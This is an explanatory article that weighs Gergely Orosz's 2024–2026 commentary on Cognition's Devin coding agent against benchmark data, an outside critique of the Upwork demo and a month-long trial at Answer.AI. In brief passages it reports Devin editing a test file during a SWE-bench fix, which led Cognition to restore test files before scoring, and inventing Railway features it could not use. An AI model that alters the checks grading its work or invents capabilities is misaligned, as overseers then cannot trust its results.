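# Gergely Orosz on Devin and the "AI software engineer" pitch

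## What did Cognition claim for Devin, and who is Gergely Orosz?

Devin is software that writes, tests and repairs computer programs from instructions in plain English. The American startup Cognition announced it on 12 March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Devin is a coding agent, which means a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line, a code editor and a web browser to carry out a programming task over many steps. The launch started an argument about whether such systems would soon replace programmers. Gergely Orosz, a former software engineer who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, said within the week that the pitch looked more like marketing than a threat to anyone's job.

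Orosz had long done the work that Cognition wanted Devin to take over. He wrote trading software at J.P. Morgan, worked on Skype's products, and moved to Skyscanner and then to Uber in Amsterdam, where he led mobile, web and backend teams, according to AI Engineer's speaker profile, *Gergely Orosz*. Lenny's Newsletter's *Leaving big tech to build the #1 technology newsletter* reports that he spent three years at Skype and four as an engineering manager at Uber, began writing his newsletter full time in September 2021, and had 200,000 subscribers a year later. His newsletter now has more than a million readers, mostly software engineers and their managers.

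Among those readers, engineers wanted to know whether their jobs were safe, and managers had to decide whether to join the queue for Devin and what to tell their teams. In *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, Orosz wrote that Devin was "spreading a lot of fear about job security", although hardly anyone could use it yet. Humberto Cuadra, a senior software engineer interviewed for LeadDev's *What is Devin and can it really replace developers?* (2024), called the launch "awesome and frightening at the same time" and expected tools like Devin to reduce demand for simple work such as building websites.

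### The launch of 12 March 2024

Cognition had been incorporated for only two months and had ten staff, who worked from Airbnbs in Silicon Valley and home offices in New York. Its founders were Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, had led a $21 million funding round. The press gave a lot of attention to the founding team's ten gold medals from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. These medals show great skill at short, self-contained puzzles, but they are weak evidence of how well a product can work in somebody else's half-million lines of code.

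The announcement consisted of a blog post and a set of videos. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, described "a tireless, skilled teammate" that could plan and carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". In the videos, Devin read a blog post and ran the image-making software it described, built and published a website that simulates the Game of Life, fixed bugs in an open-source book on competitive programming, and set up training for another language model when given only a link to a research project. Cognition also claimed that Devin had passed "practical engineering interviews from leading AI companies", without naming the companies, and that it had completed paid jobs on the freelance site Upwork. In a video of one such job, Devin got a computer vision model running and wrote a report on the results. Programmers outside the company soon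 disputed what this video proved.

Wu's post could be read as pitching Devin as either a helper for engineers or a substitute for them. Wu promised that engineers would be free for "more interesting problems", and closed the post with an invitation to "Hire Devin".

Outsiders had little way to check these claims. People who wanted to try Devin had to join a waitlist, and ETCentric's *Startup Cognition Launches AI Software Coding Engine Devin* noted that Cognition had not allowed independent testing. Wu (2024) told a conference audience in *The Making of Devin* that there were still substantial waitlists in June 2024. The public evidence at launch was therefore limited to Cognition's own videos, accounts from people with early access, and one benchmark score.

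The press was less cautious than that evidence warranted. The launch-day headline, preserved on Bloomberg Law as *Gold-Medalist Coders Build an AI That Can Do Their Job for Them* (2024), stated Cognition's whole claim as fact. The article was more guarded. In the long extract that Slashdot posted under the same title, the reporter begins by asking whether AI is a bubble and describes Devin as "in the vein of Copilot", GitHub's coding assistant, but "next-level". But the reporter also wrote that Devin could finish an entire software project on its own, and SiliconANGLE's *Cognition launches Devin, a generative AI-powered coding engineer* (2024) contrasted it with Copilot in the same way.

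Some of the praise came from friends of the company. Patrick Collison, a cofounder of the payments firm Stripe, wrote that the examples were not just cherry-picked and that Devin was "very impressive in practice". Wu had thanked Collison by name in the launch post's paragraph on funding. Pietro Schirano of the startup EverArt liked the demo but told LeadDev that a developer could get many of the same things just by asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

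### How a coding agent fixes a bug

A bug that Cognition published as an example shows the difference between an agent and an assistant. The Python library scikit-learn includes a tool that sorts data into overlapping clusters. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the tool can fit the data several times and keep the best attempt. Somebody filed a GitHub issue (a bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub) because the score the tool stored afterwards did not always belong to the best attempt, and suggested a one-line fix.

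Suppose a developer tackles this with a coding assistant. GitHub Copilot was the leading one, with more than 1.3 million paying subscribers by January 2024, according to Microsoft. The developer reads the report, finds the right file, puts the cursor in the right place, and accepts or rejects the line that Copilot proposes. Then the developer runs the tests and works out what any failure means. The assistant supplies text, and the developer makes every decision about what to do next. Wu explained the distinction in much the same way, saying that a language model continues a text it is given, whereas an agent must also consistently choose useful actions.

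In an agent, the software around the model sends it the issue and a list of available commands. The model replies with brief reasoning and one command, which the software executes before returning the output. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit. Cognition has published only an outline of Devin's design, but Princeton researchers built and published an agent of the same kind in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024). They gave their model commands to search the project for a word, open a file a hundred lines at a time, replace a range of lines, and run a program. In successful runs, the model began by either writing a small script to reproduce the bug or searching for the faulty code. From about the fifth turn on, it mostly alternated between editing code and running it.

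Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes how Devin fixed a scikit-learn bug. Devin first put the suggested line exactly where the bug report said it should go, but the line used a variable that did not exist yet at that point in the program. Devin then copied the test code from the bug report into the project's test file and ran it, which produced errors. It used the error messages to correct its edit, which a model that answers only once could not have done, then ran the test again, saw it pass and stopped.

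The agent can also get stuck in the loop after a mistake. In just over half of SWE-agent's runs, at least one edit failed because it would have introduced an error such as broken syntax. Attempts to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21. Yang and colleagues concluded that a bigger budget would probably not help much, because runs that succeeded usually did so early.

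### SWE-bench and the 13.86% result

The benchmark score was the easiest of Cognition's claims to check. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested models on real maintenance work instead of short programming exercises. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (code changes submitted for review) from 12 popular Python projects and selected the accepted ones that resolved a GitHub issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

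In each task, the system receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must produce an edit. The scoring program applies the edit and runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with others (a median of 51) that check whether older features still work. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. The average project has 438,000 lines of code and the average human fix changes about 33 of them, so much of the difficulty is finding where to make the change.

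Cognition compared Devin with two earlier results, both from Anthropic's model Claude 2. For the 1.96% result, a text-search program picked out files that shared words with the issue and pasted them into the model's input. The search was crude and, in one typical setting, missed every file that needed changing in almost half the tasks. For the 4.80% result, the researchers gave the model exactly the files that the human fix had changed. Cognition called this "assisted" and the text-search version "unassisted". In both, Claude 2 had to write its whole answer in one go, without being able to open another file, run a test or see an error message.

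Cognition had to adapt the test for an agent. Its staff installed each project's software environment in advance, then gave Devin a standard instruction with the text of the issue, 45 minutes, and no further human help. They deleted the project's later history and its link to GitHub so that Devin could not download the real fix, and they checked the successful runs by hand for copying from the web. After each run they restored the test files to their original state, in case Devin had altered them, and then scored the edit. They used a random quarter of the benchmark, 570 tasks, and Devin solved 79, or 13.86%. The margin of sampling error is about three percentage points, far too small to account for the gap to 4.80%. Of the successful runs, 72% took more than ten minutes.

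Rechecking has supported the number. Cognition published Devin's edits, and OpenDevin, an open-source project to build a similar agent, scored them again. It confirmed 76 of the 79 successes and found 7 more among the supposed failures, for a total of 83. It could not confirm the scikit-learn repair, one of the remaining three, because Devin had edited the test file and OpenDevin's scoring, unlike Cognition's, did not undo such changes first. OpenDevin also found that the software projects' own fixes failed the tests in 120 of the 570 tasks, at least in OpenDevin's set-up.

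Some tasks were also close to impossible because their descriptions left out details that the tests checked. One required an error message whose exact wording the issue never mentioned. When Cognition let Devin see the final tests on a separate sample of 100 tasks, it solved 23%. That figure isn't comparable with the others, but it suggests that vague specifications were part of the problem. The benchmark's makers now also offer a subset of 500 tasks that people have screened. According to SWE-bench's site, by July 2025 an agent written in a hundred lines of Python solved 65% of those.

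The 13.86% is harder to compare with earlier models' results. A note in Wu's launch post stated that Devin was unassisted "whereas all other models were assisted", but this put Devin at a disadvantage only in the choice of files. Otherwise Devin had the advantage, since it could explore the whole project, run code and correct itself for 45 minutes. Three days later, Cognition conceded in its technical report that neither of the earlier settings was "strictly comparable" with an agent's, and said that it had used the higher figure in its chart for that reason. Claude 2 was also no longer the strongest model for comparison. Its successor, Claude 3 Opus, solved 3.79% when given files by the same text search.

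SWE-agent is the best evidence on how much of the gap came from the agent loop, because Yang and colleagues held the model fixed. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the benchmark when it answered once and 12.47% when it worked as an agent. On a smaller set of 300 tasks, it solved 2.67% with a single answer, 11% with an ordinary command line, and 18% with commands the researchers designed for it.

| System | How it got the relevant files | Could run code | Tasks solved |
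|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | text search | no | 1.31% |
| Claude 2 | text search | no | 1.96% |
| Claude 3 Opus | text search | no | 3.79% |
| Claude 2 | received the right files | no | 4.80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent | found them itself | yes | 12.47% |
| Devin (570 tasks) | found them itself | yes | 13.86% |

In Cognition's defence, customers don't care whether a product's strength comes from the model or the software around it, and working through a problem step by step is closer to what programmers do than answering in one go. But the launch post compared Devin's score with "the previous state-of-the-art", which a reader could easily take to mean a seven-fold lead over rival products. Within about two months, a university group had published a free agent whose score was within the sampling error of Devin's, which suggests that Cognition led on this benchmark mostly because it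 was early.

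## What did Orosz argue in March 2024, and how strong was the argument?

Orosz (2024), in *The Pulse #85*, responded to Cognition two days after it launched Devin. He writes The Pulse, a news series, mostly for paying subscribers, but he made the part about Devin free the following week. He thought the media campaign was "overreaching" and asked whether the launch might be "a well-choreographed show performed out of necessity". He discussed both what Devin could do and why a startup would want people to believe it could do more.

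### One issue in seven

Devin fixed about one in seven of the GitHub issues it attempted in SWE-bench. Orosz called that impressive, but he expected junior engineers to do at least as well and senior engineers to solve almost all the issues.

The human half of this comparison is a guess, because Orosz cited no test of engineers on the benchmark. The benchmark's conditions are also harsher than an ordinary working day. Devin could not ask the person who filed a bug report what they meant, and it never saw the tests used to grade its work. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI reported that it had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each task, and set a task aside if any of the three found a serious problem. This screening flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct fix. Seniority wouldn't help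 an engineer pass a test that requires an exact error message missing from the issue.

OpenAI admits that its filter was probably too strict, but it too expected a typical engineer to score below 100%. It found that GPT-4o, in the best open-source set-up, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the 500 screened tasks. The screened tasks were somewhat easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. If Devin's score had risen by the same proportion, it would have been about 29%.

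The closest thing to a human score comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of projects in the benchmark to review code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes included 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. That figure partly reflects reviewers' tastes, and the maintainers had to work without their usual automated checks. Still, it suggests that "almost 7" out of 7 was a generous estimate for experienced engineers.

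Another of METR's results supports Orosz's argument. Even after adjusting for how strict the reviewers were, METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing fixes by agents from 2024 and 2025. The projects would therefore probably not have accepted all 79 of Devin's successful fixes.

The gap between Devin and a good engineer was therefore smaller than Orosz supposed, but still large enough to support his argument. OpenAI's screeners estimated that an experienced engineer could do 77.8% of the tasks in under an hour each. If a system fails at most jobs of that size, an engineer has to check everything it produces to find the ones that worked. This was enough to rebut headlines about an AI that could do programmers' jobs, but not to show how long the rebuttal would remain true.

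### Judging Devin from its videos

Orosz complained that the public had only video demos and accounts from people with access. He also looked at Cognition's website, hoping to find that Devin had built parts of it, but found no sign of this. The website is a poor test because a visitor usually can't tell who or what wrote a page, and a startup may well put up its site before its product works.

Orosz's complaint about the lack of evidence was fair, but it was soon out of date. The day after he wrote it, Cognition published its technical report along with Devin's code edits, which anyone could check. The free version of the article still described videos and users' accounts as the only evidence.

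Orosz had not used Devin himself, but his impression from the videos was that it was a "heavily work-in-progress prototype". People who had used it in that first week had a higher opinion of it, though LeadDev described these early testers as friendly to the company. Alex Atallah, a former chief technical officer of the online marketplace OpenSea, called it the first AI agent he had used that felt like "a real, useful person", according to LeadDev. Eerke Boiten, a professor at De Montfort University, told the same outlet that he expected systematic errors and wasn't sure that an engineer could get a project back on track afterwards. Like most of the sceptics that week, Boiten had not tried Devin, and he was open about reasoning from principle.

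### Agent or copilot?

Orosz also thought Devin was "more a copilot" than a replacement for a developer, because it made mistakes, needed input and got stuck on six bugs out of seven. This confuses how a tool works with how well it works. Devin had worked through the benchmark without human help, which made it an agent even though it usually failed, and Orosz called it an agent elsewhere in the article.

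His argument was stronger if he meant that customers would still need developers. Even Wu, in the launch post, offered to have Devin "independently complete tasks for you to review", which assumes that the customer employs someone able to review them.

The distinction between an assistant and an agent matters most when the underlying models improve. Developers work faster with a better assistant but still direct each step, whereas a better agent finishes more tasks alone, so the developers' share of the work shrinks. By treating Devin as a mediocre copilot, Orosz made it easy to overlook how much would change if it succeeded more often.

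### Why promise to replace engineers?

In the most original part of the article, Orosz suggested that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had left startups little room to compete. Copilot came out in 2021, and of the alternatives he had reviewed, only Tabnine was older. The rest came out at least a year after Copilot. Companies that kept their code on GitHub would naturally choose Copilot, those that searched their code with Sourcegraph would choose its assistant, Cody, and Replit's users would choose Replit's. He saw no reason for developers to swap any of these for a newcomer's assistant and open their code to an unknown company. He concluded that one of the few ways left to launch a startup was to claim that its product would replace engineers altogether.

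Copilot's position was as strong as he believed. Its paid subscriptions had grown 30% in one quarter, and CIO Dive reported that the consulting firm Accenture planned to give it to 50,000 developers. Orosz put the price at $20 a month, which was about right for companies. Individuals paid $10, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft losing money on each GitHub Copilot customer*. Even the higher price may have been below cost, and few startups could have afforded to match that. TechRadar's *Microsoft is reportedly losing huge amounts of money on GitHub Copilot* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on one unnamed source, that Microsoft lost an average of $20 per user per month in early 2023 and up to $80 on some users.

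Orosz's other example was Magic.dev, a San Francisco startup that had shown no product or demo. As McKay reported in *Magic AI Secures $117 Million to Build an AI Software Engineer*, the company wanted its system to act more as a coworker than a copilot. Nat Friedman, who had run GitHub when Copilot launched, and Daniel Gross invested $100 million. Gross announced that Magic was building "a superhuman software engineer". Freethink's *AI startup Magic is building a "superhuman software engineer"* also quotes him asking, "If a copilot generates $10b of revenue, how much is a colleague worth?"

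That question points to a simpler motive than desperation. Orosz noted that engineers' salaries are among the largest costs at many technology companies, so a product sold as an alternative to hiring engineers could earn far more than one that competes with Copilot. The founders may also have meant what they said. Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI* says Steinberger started Magic in 2022, after deciding that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) was closer than he had thought, and that he wanted to automate the software engineering needed to reach it. Founders can act from both conviction and commercial pressure, and Orosz had no evidence to show which was at work.

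Cursor and Windsurf are a bigger problem for his argument, because both grew by selling tools to developers. Windsurf, an editor with a built-in assistant, came from a company then called Codeium. In August 2024 Codeium announced a funding round that valued it at $1.25 billion, on the same day that Magic announced another $320 million in funding (SiliconANGLE, 2024). By July 2025 Windsurf had hundreds of thousands of daily users and annualised sales of $82 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025). Cognition, which had launched with an AI software engineer, was therefore buying an editor made for human developers. By December 2025 Cursor was large enough to buy Graphite, a startup whose tools help developers review code, according to Nolan's *Cursor acquires code review startup Graphite as AI coding competition heats up* (2025).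 Magic still offered no self-serve product in 2026, according to the product directory AI Tools Atlas.

Orosz had overestimated two barriers. Developers were willing to switch, and a newcomer didn't have to pay the whole cost of building its own models. Windsurf, for example, ran some of its features on Anthropic's Claude. Relying on another company's model was risky, though. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic cut off access after news broke that OpenAI wanted to buy Windsurf. Promising to replace engineers was a very effective way to get attention, but it was far from the only way into the market.

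Even a correct account of Cognition's motives would not settle whether Devin worked, though a reason to exaggerate would justify checking the company's claims more closely. Orosz's claims deserve the same scrutiny, given who reads him. UXDX's *Cross-Functional #182* relays a post in which he declined to promote startups that aimed to replace engineers completely and said the prospect worried him.

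### COBOL and the long record of failed predictions

Orosz wrote that people have been promising an end to programmers since the 1960s. His main example was COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that uses English words so that business people can write programs. Companies ended up hiring COBOL programmers, and banks and insurers still need them. Later frameworks and no-code tools, which let people build software without writing code, partly succeeded too, and companies kept hiring developers.

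In the article, Orosz wrongly credited the design of COBOL to the computer scientist Grace Hopper. Sammet (2000), in *The real creators of Cobol*, calls the idea of a single creator a myth and attributes the language to a committee. Jean Sammet herself chaired the group that developed the language's statements, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Jean E. Sammet*. Hopper advised the committee, and her earlier language FLOW-MATIC was a major influence on COBOL.

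The committee's aims were also broader than Orosz suggested. It wanted programs that would run on different manufacturers' computers. A 1959 survey that Orosz quoted found that an average installation spent $800,000 on programming and would need another $600,000 to move its programs to new hardware. By December 1960 the same COBOL program ran, with minor changes, on two manufacturers' machines. The committee did want a language that suited inexperienced programmers, but that would increase the number of people who could program. COBOL is therefore a weaker example of a failed attempt to get rid of programmers than the article implies.

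The history does support the modest conclusion that arguments going directly from "this tool writes code" to "we will need fewer programmers" have a poor record. COBOL let people write "MOVE x TO y", which was easier than the notation it replaced, but somebody still had to decide what a payroll program should do when an employee left mid-month, find out why the totals were wrong, and change the program when the tax rules changed. Cheaper programming also made it worthwhile to computerise more of a business.

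The pattern could break if a tool also took over the deciding, debugging and changing, or if demand for software stopped keeping up with productivity. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI, identified much the same two conditions in *On Devin* (2024), published the week after the launch. He thought Devin would make coding skills more valuable until people had all the code they needed or the AI could manage without a coder. He expected this to be "a ways off".

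Orosz conceded that AI tools might be "a much bigger leap" than COBOL, but he countered that language models tend to make things up and that little was known about how they would perform on unfamiliar technologies. He also observed that programming is one of the few fields where a second step, testing the code, can catch what a model makes up. This is a good reason to expect agents to succeed at programming before they succeed at most other work, and it weakens his conclusion.

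### The forecasts, and what Mowshowitz saw

Orosz expected developers' tools to look different in five years. He dismissed the prediction that "AI developers" would do most of the work as "necessary messaging" for startups. He wrote that if the future was "AI coding buddies", they would most likely be improved versions of Copilot, Cody and tools from other established suppliers such as JetBrains and GitLab.

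The dismissal relies entirely on the commercial argument, which explains why startups would predict such a future but gives no reason to think they are wrong. The guess about suppliers was reasonable for March 2024, since those companies already had developers as customers, but it left out the companies that make the models. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, drove the shift in programming that Nolan (2026) described in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*.

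Mowshowitz looked at much the same evidence and was far more impressed. He assumed by default that demos were cherry-picked, but he trusted Patrick Collison's account. He also gave some weight to a half-hour video of the developer Mckay Wrigley using Devin, though he warned that Wrigley was enthusiastic about everything in AI. He concluded that Devin was "clearly a big step up, and more steps up are coming". But he mistook the main number, Devin's 13.8% score on SWE-bench, for the share of real Upwork jobs it could complete. Cognition's launch post gave no success rate for Upwork.

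Orosz and Mowshowitz mostly agreed about Devin as it was then. Mowshowitz also thought it was a long way from automating software engineering. He worried that agents would write code that was hard to maintain and go along with bad ideas that a senior engineer would refuse. He accepted an estimate from Bindu Reddy, an AI executive who was sceptical of Devin, that automation was at least three to five years away, and remarked that this was not many years.

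Orosz extrapolated from Devin's failure rate of six in seven, while Mowshowitz extrapolated from its improvement over earlier systems. Much of that improvement probably came from putting a model in a loop with tools, a gain that developers can make only once. Mowshowitz's case therefore depended on his other prediction that the next generation of models would make agents much better. That was a serious argument, and Orosz offered no answer to it in his article beyond the record of past failures.

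Optimists could also expect too much. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's essay had bet a friend that some agent would score above 80% on SWE-bench within six months. In early August 2024 the best score was 20%, according to OpenAI. The reader paid up, and complained that the benchmark was so broken that the bet had probably been unwinnable.

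## Did the first outside tests of Devin bear Orosz out?

Orosz had judged Devin without using it, as had most of the people who agreed with him. Over the next ten months, other programmers critiqued one of Cognition's videos, matched Devin's benchmark score with free software, and then tried Devin on their own work. Their results mostly supported his low opinion of the product, but not his view that it was really a copilot, because the most thorough testers complained that they had too few chances to steer it.

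### The Upwork video

Cognition advertised *Devin's Upwork Side Hustle*, its video of Devin doing a freelance job, with the words "Watch Devin make money taking on messy Upwork tasks!" On 9 April 2024 Carl Brown, a software developer, posted a frame-by-frame analysis on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs (2024), in which he said the video did not show Devin doing that.

The client was a YouTuber named Felipe who makes videos about computer vision. He wanted to run some ready-made models from a GitHub repository but could not get the right versions of the software to work together. 80 Level's *“First AI Software Engineer” Creators Are Accused of Lying* quotes his advertisement, which asked for an estimate and specified that "your deliverable will be detailed instructions on how to do it" on a server rented from Amazon. Cognition left out the request for instructions, giving Devin only the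 opening sentence about running the models and telling it to "figure it out". Felipe later published a video titled *Devin didn't solve my computer vision project*.

The missing instructions were more Cognition's fault than Devin's, but cutting the request also removed a large part of the job. Brown spent several minutes on the questions a freelancer would have to settle with Felipe before starting, and Cognition's version of the task skipped all of them.

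Brown also thought the work was poor. The project's README, the file that explains how to use it, already contained the command Devin needed. Analytics India Magazine quotes Brown saying that, once he had a suitable cloud machine, he only had to "run two commands with the right paths". Devin instead wrote new code, including a clumsy loop for handling data, and then corrected errors in it. Devin had created the file it repaired, which was not in the repository, but a casual viewer would think Devin was finding bugs in the client's software.

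It is fine for an agent to correct its own mistakes, which is how Devin fixed the scikit-learn bug. Brown objected that all this activity made an easy job look hard.

Brown reproduced Devin's result in 36 minutes and estimated that Devin had needed at least six hours, perhaps more than a day. The chat messages in the video run from 15:24 to 21:41, according to prog.world's *Devin AI*. Brown had repeated what Devin did, which wasn't the job Felipe had advertised, so 80 Level was wrong to conclude that he had solved the client's real problem in half an hour. He also already knew from the video where Devin had ended up. Elapsed time is a harsh measure for software that works unattended, because six hours would matter little to a customer if the result were right and nobody had to watch.

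Brown was less hostile to the technology than his video's title, which accused Cognition of an "Upwork lie", might suggest. Tangermann's *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* quotes him calling Devin's performance "kind of impressive". But he called the promise that viewers would see Devin get paid for doing work "just a lie".

Cognition does not seem to have answered Brown point by point. According to *Devin (Cognition AI)*, an anonymous profile of the company, Cognition did not reply in the discussion of his video on Hacker News, a programmers' forum. Cognition's launch post on X, which included the Upwork claim, had 31.4 million views by June 2026, according to the profile. Brown's video had about 540,000 on one copy of its YouTube page, so many people who saw the claim probably missed his objection.

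### A free agent with a similar score

Nine days after Brown's video, Orosz ran the headline "Devin reversing ambitious claims" in *The Pulse #90*. Only paying subscribers can read the issue, but a public list of the year's articles (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2024) includes a two-sentence summary. In the summary, he wrote that Devin "tones down expectations and has been outperformed by an open source tool", but did not name the tool or say which claims Cognition had reversed.

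Orosz probably meant SWE-agent, which the Princeton researchers released that month. If he was referring to its overall SWE-bench score, "outperformed" was wrong, because SWE-agent solved about 12.5% of the tasks and Devin 13.86%. His description was more accurate by June. In *How do AI software engineering agents work?*, Orosz (2024) interviewed Ofir Press, one of SWE-agent's developers, and wrote that the tool "performs comparably" to Devin.

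Devin's small lead could easily be due to chance. Devin solved 79 of 570 tasks. An agent with SWE-agent's success rate would solve about 71 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about eight. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a third of the time. OpenDevin's rescoring credited Devin with 83 tasks, which increases the lead to one and a half standard deviations, still well within the range of chance. This is a rough calculation, and comparing both agents on the same 570 tasks would be more sensitive, but the published scores are not good evidence that either agent was better.

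SWE-agent usually took about ten turns to submit a fix, and each attempt cost around $2 in GPT-4 Turbo fees. At a success rate of one in eight, that comes to about $16 per solved issue, not including the cost of paying an engineer to check which fixes work.

Orosz misread one of the researchers' figures. He wrote that SWE-agent's linter, a program that checks code for basic errors, found errors in 51.7% of edits, and thought this might be on a par with a less experienced engineer. The figure is the share of runs in which at least one edit failed. A run can include many edits, so the error rate per edit was probably much lower, and the figure doesn't support his comparison.

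Seven people built SWE-agent in six months, and only two of them worked on it full time. That supports Orosz's suspicion that Cognition's marketing was ahead of its technology. It gives much weaker support to the other half of his March argument, that developers had little to fear, because if a small university team could match Devin, agents were easy to build and plenty of companies would soon build them. By June, Orosz had warmed to agents, calling them "an impressive step up from LLMs", meaning language models used on their own. He also praised the Princeton team for publishing its work, while Devin was still closed to most people.

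### $500 a month

Devin was still not open to the public late in 2024. Analytics India Magazine thought interest in it had faded because developers had to ask Cognition for access, whereas they could try Cursor immediately. Cognition opened Devin to the public that December, starting at $500 a month for engineering teams.

Orosz (2024) returned to the subject on 12 December in *The Pulse #118*. This issue is also for subscribers, but in the public summary he wrote that Devin looked less useful to hands-on engineers than a code editor with AI built in. He thought it might still have "valid use cases in larger codebases", perhaps doing "work that interns or junior engineers would have been hired to do". He warned early-career engineers that they would have to adapt "fast".

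This is a bigger change than the mild wording suggests. In March, Orosz had dismissed Devin's benchmark score partly by saying that junior engineers would do at least as well. Nine months later, he thought companies might use Devin instead of hiring some of them. That is a small version of the claim he had called a marketing stunt. The public summary contains no evidence for his new view, though Devin's price is consistent with it. At $500 a month, Devin costs 25 times what he had quoted for Copilot, but $6,000 a year is a small fraction of a junior engineer's salary in most places where Cognition would sell it.

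### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

A fuller test came out a month after the release. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) described using Devin at Answer.AI, a research lab that often tries out AI tools for developers. They sent it requests through Slack, and it worked in a container, which isolated its experiments from their own systems. They gave it 20 tasks from their own work and judged the results themselves.

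Devin's first two tasks went well. It copied data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, needing a person for only a few minutes, and talked the user through Google's confusing menus for granting access. Using only his phone, Whitaker then got it to build a tool for checking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. Of the remaining 18 tasks, one succeeded, a set of research notes on building a chat bot. The code in those notes was not entirely correct, but the user had mainly wanted an outline.

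| Kind of task | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 14 |

Some of the failures wasted a lot of time. One tester asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which Railway does not allow. Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features that Railway does not have. The testers counted this as inconclusive because the task was impossible. Another user spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a new feature, then gave up and wrote it in about 90 minutes. Devin also produced a colour theme for a web page that looked right until the user tried to change it and found that it did nothing and the page was showing the default colours.

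Husain and colleagues were most bothered that they could not predict which tasks would work. A tool that succeeds 15% of the time can still be useful if its users know which tasks to give it. Otherwise they have to check every result, and the Answer.AI team often spent longer trying to rescue a bad one. Whitaker concluded that the tasks Devin could do were so small and well defined that he could do them faster himself.

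All three successes came from new projects or research, and none from the nine tasks on existing code. This may be a pattern, though the testers did not claim one. The evidence is weak, because three successes spread at random among the 20 tasks would include none on existing code about one time in seven.

The overall success rate is also uncertain, because three successes in 20 tasks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Even that range assumes the tasks were a fair sample of programming work, when they were just what one small team needed that month. Three of the five failures on existing projects involved nbdev, an unusual tool for writing software in notebooks. Husain said that Devin struggled with the lab's internal tools despite plenty of documentation, though he had not had this trouble with Cursor. Many companies have unusual tools of their own, so the difficulty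 is realistic, but Devin might have done better for a team with a more ordinary set-up. The trial also covered only Devin as it was that winter.

The press made the evidence look stronger than it was. TweakTown reported the result, then cited "another analysis" by Husain, Flath and Whitaker with similar findings, apparently without noticing that it was the same trial. The Register reported in *‘First AI software engineer’ is bad at its job* (2025) that Cognition had not responded to a request for comment.

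Still, the trial is the best early evidence on Orosz's judgements, because the testers used Devin for real work and published the failures task by task. In March he had called Devin a "heavily work-in-progress prototype", and that description still fitted nine months later, when Answer.AI tested the product for a month. His December comparison with AI editors also held up. The testers preferred Cursor for most of this work because it let them correct mistakes step by step, while Devin pursued bad ideas for days. None of the 20 tasks was described as work on a very large codebase, so the trial could not test Orosz's suggestion that Devin might be useful there.

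### Was the demo faked?

In *The Pulse #137*, Orosz (2025) corrected his newsletter's earlier report that the startup Builder.ai had used 700 engineers to fake its AI. Former employees had told him that the company had built a real code generator. A month later, in July 2025, he wrote in a post that Cognition had "faked their launch demo" and had no traction with developers.

"Faked" suggests that somebody staged the footage, for instance by crediting Devin with code a person wrote. Brown's case did not depend on that claim, and he would hardly have called Devin's work "kind of impressive" if he had thought a person was doing it. Palazzolo's (2024) headline in The Information, *When Does ‘Fake It Till You Make It’ Just Become ‘Faking It’?*, raised the possibility of fakery, but she described Brown's findings as "inconsistencies".

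"Misdescribed" fits the evidence better. Devin ran the models but did not do the job Felipe had advertised, and Brown found nothing in the video to show that anyone had paid for the work. The misdescription was serious because someone at Cognition had cut down the client's request before giving it to Devin, so the company had enough information to know the advertising was wrong. Orosz's post was also too broad, because the Upwork video was only one of several at the launch, and the SWE-bench result had survived an outside check.

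His remark about traction is harder to defend if it was about Devin's business. Devin's annualised revenue rose from $1 million in September 2024 to $73 million by June 2025, according to Metacast's *Scott Wu, Cognition* (2026). Orosz may have meant that few programmers chose Devin for themselves, which could be true even though employers were buying it.

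## What can coding agents do now, and how did Orosz's view change?

Six months after accusing Cognition of faking its launch demo, Orosz had stopped writing code by hand. In *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?* (6 January 2026), he described spending the winter break on features he had put off for months, such as group subscriptions for companies. He gave the work to two recent models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He put a few hundred lines of code into production by prompting the models, reading their output, checking that the tests passed and prompting again.

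Orosz did some of this on his phone while travelling. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote changes and opened pull requests. GitHub ran the tests that Claude could not, and Orosz reviewed and merged the results. Wu had offered much the same arrangement in the Devin launch post, where an agent would complete tasks for the customer to review, but now the agent's work was good enough for Orosz to merge.

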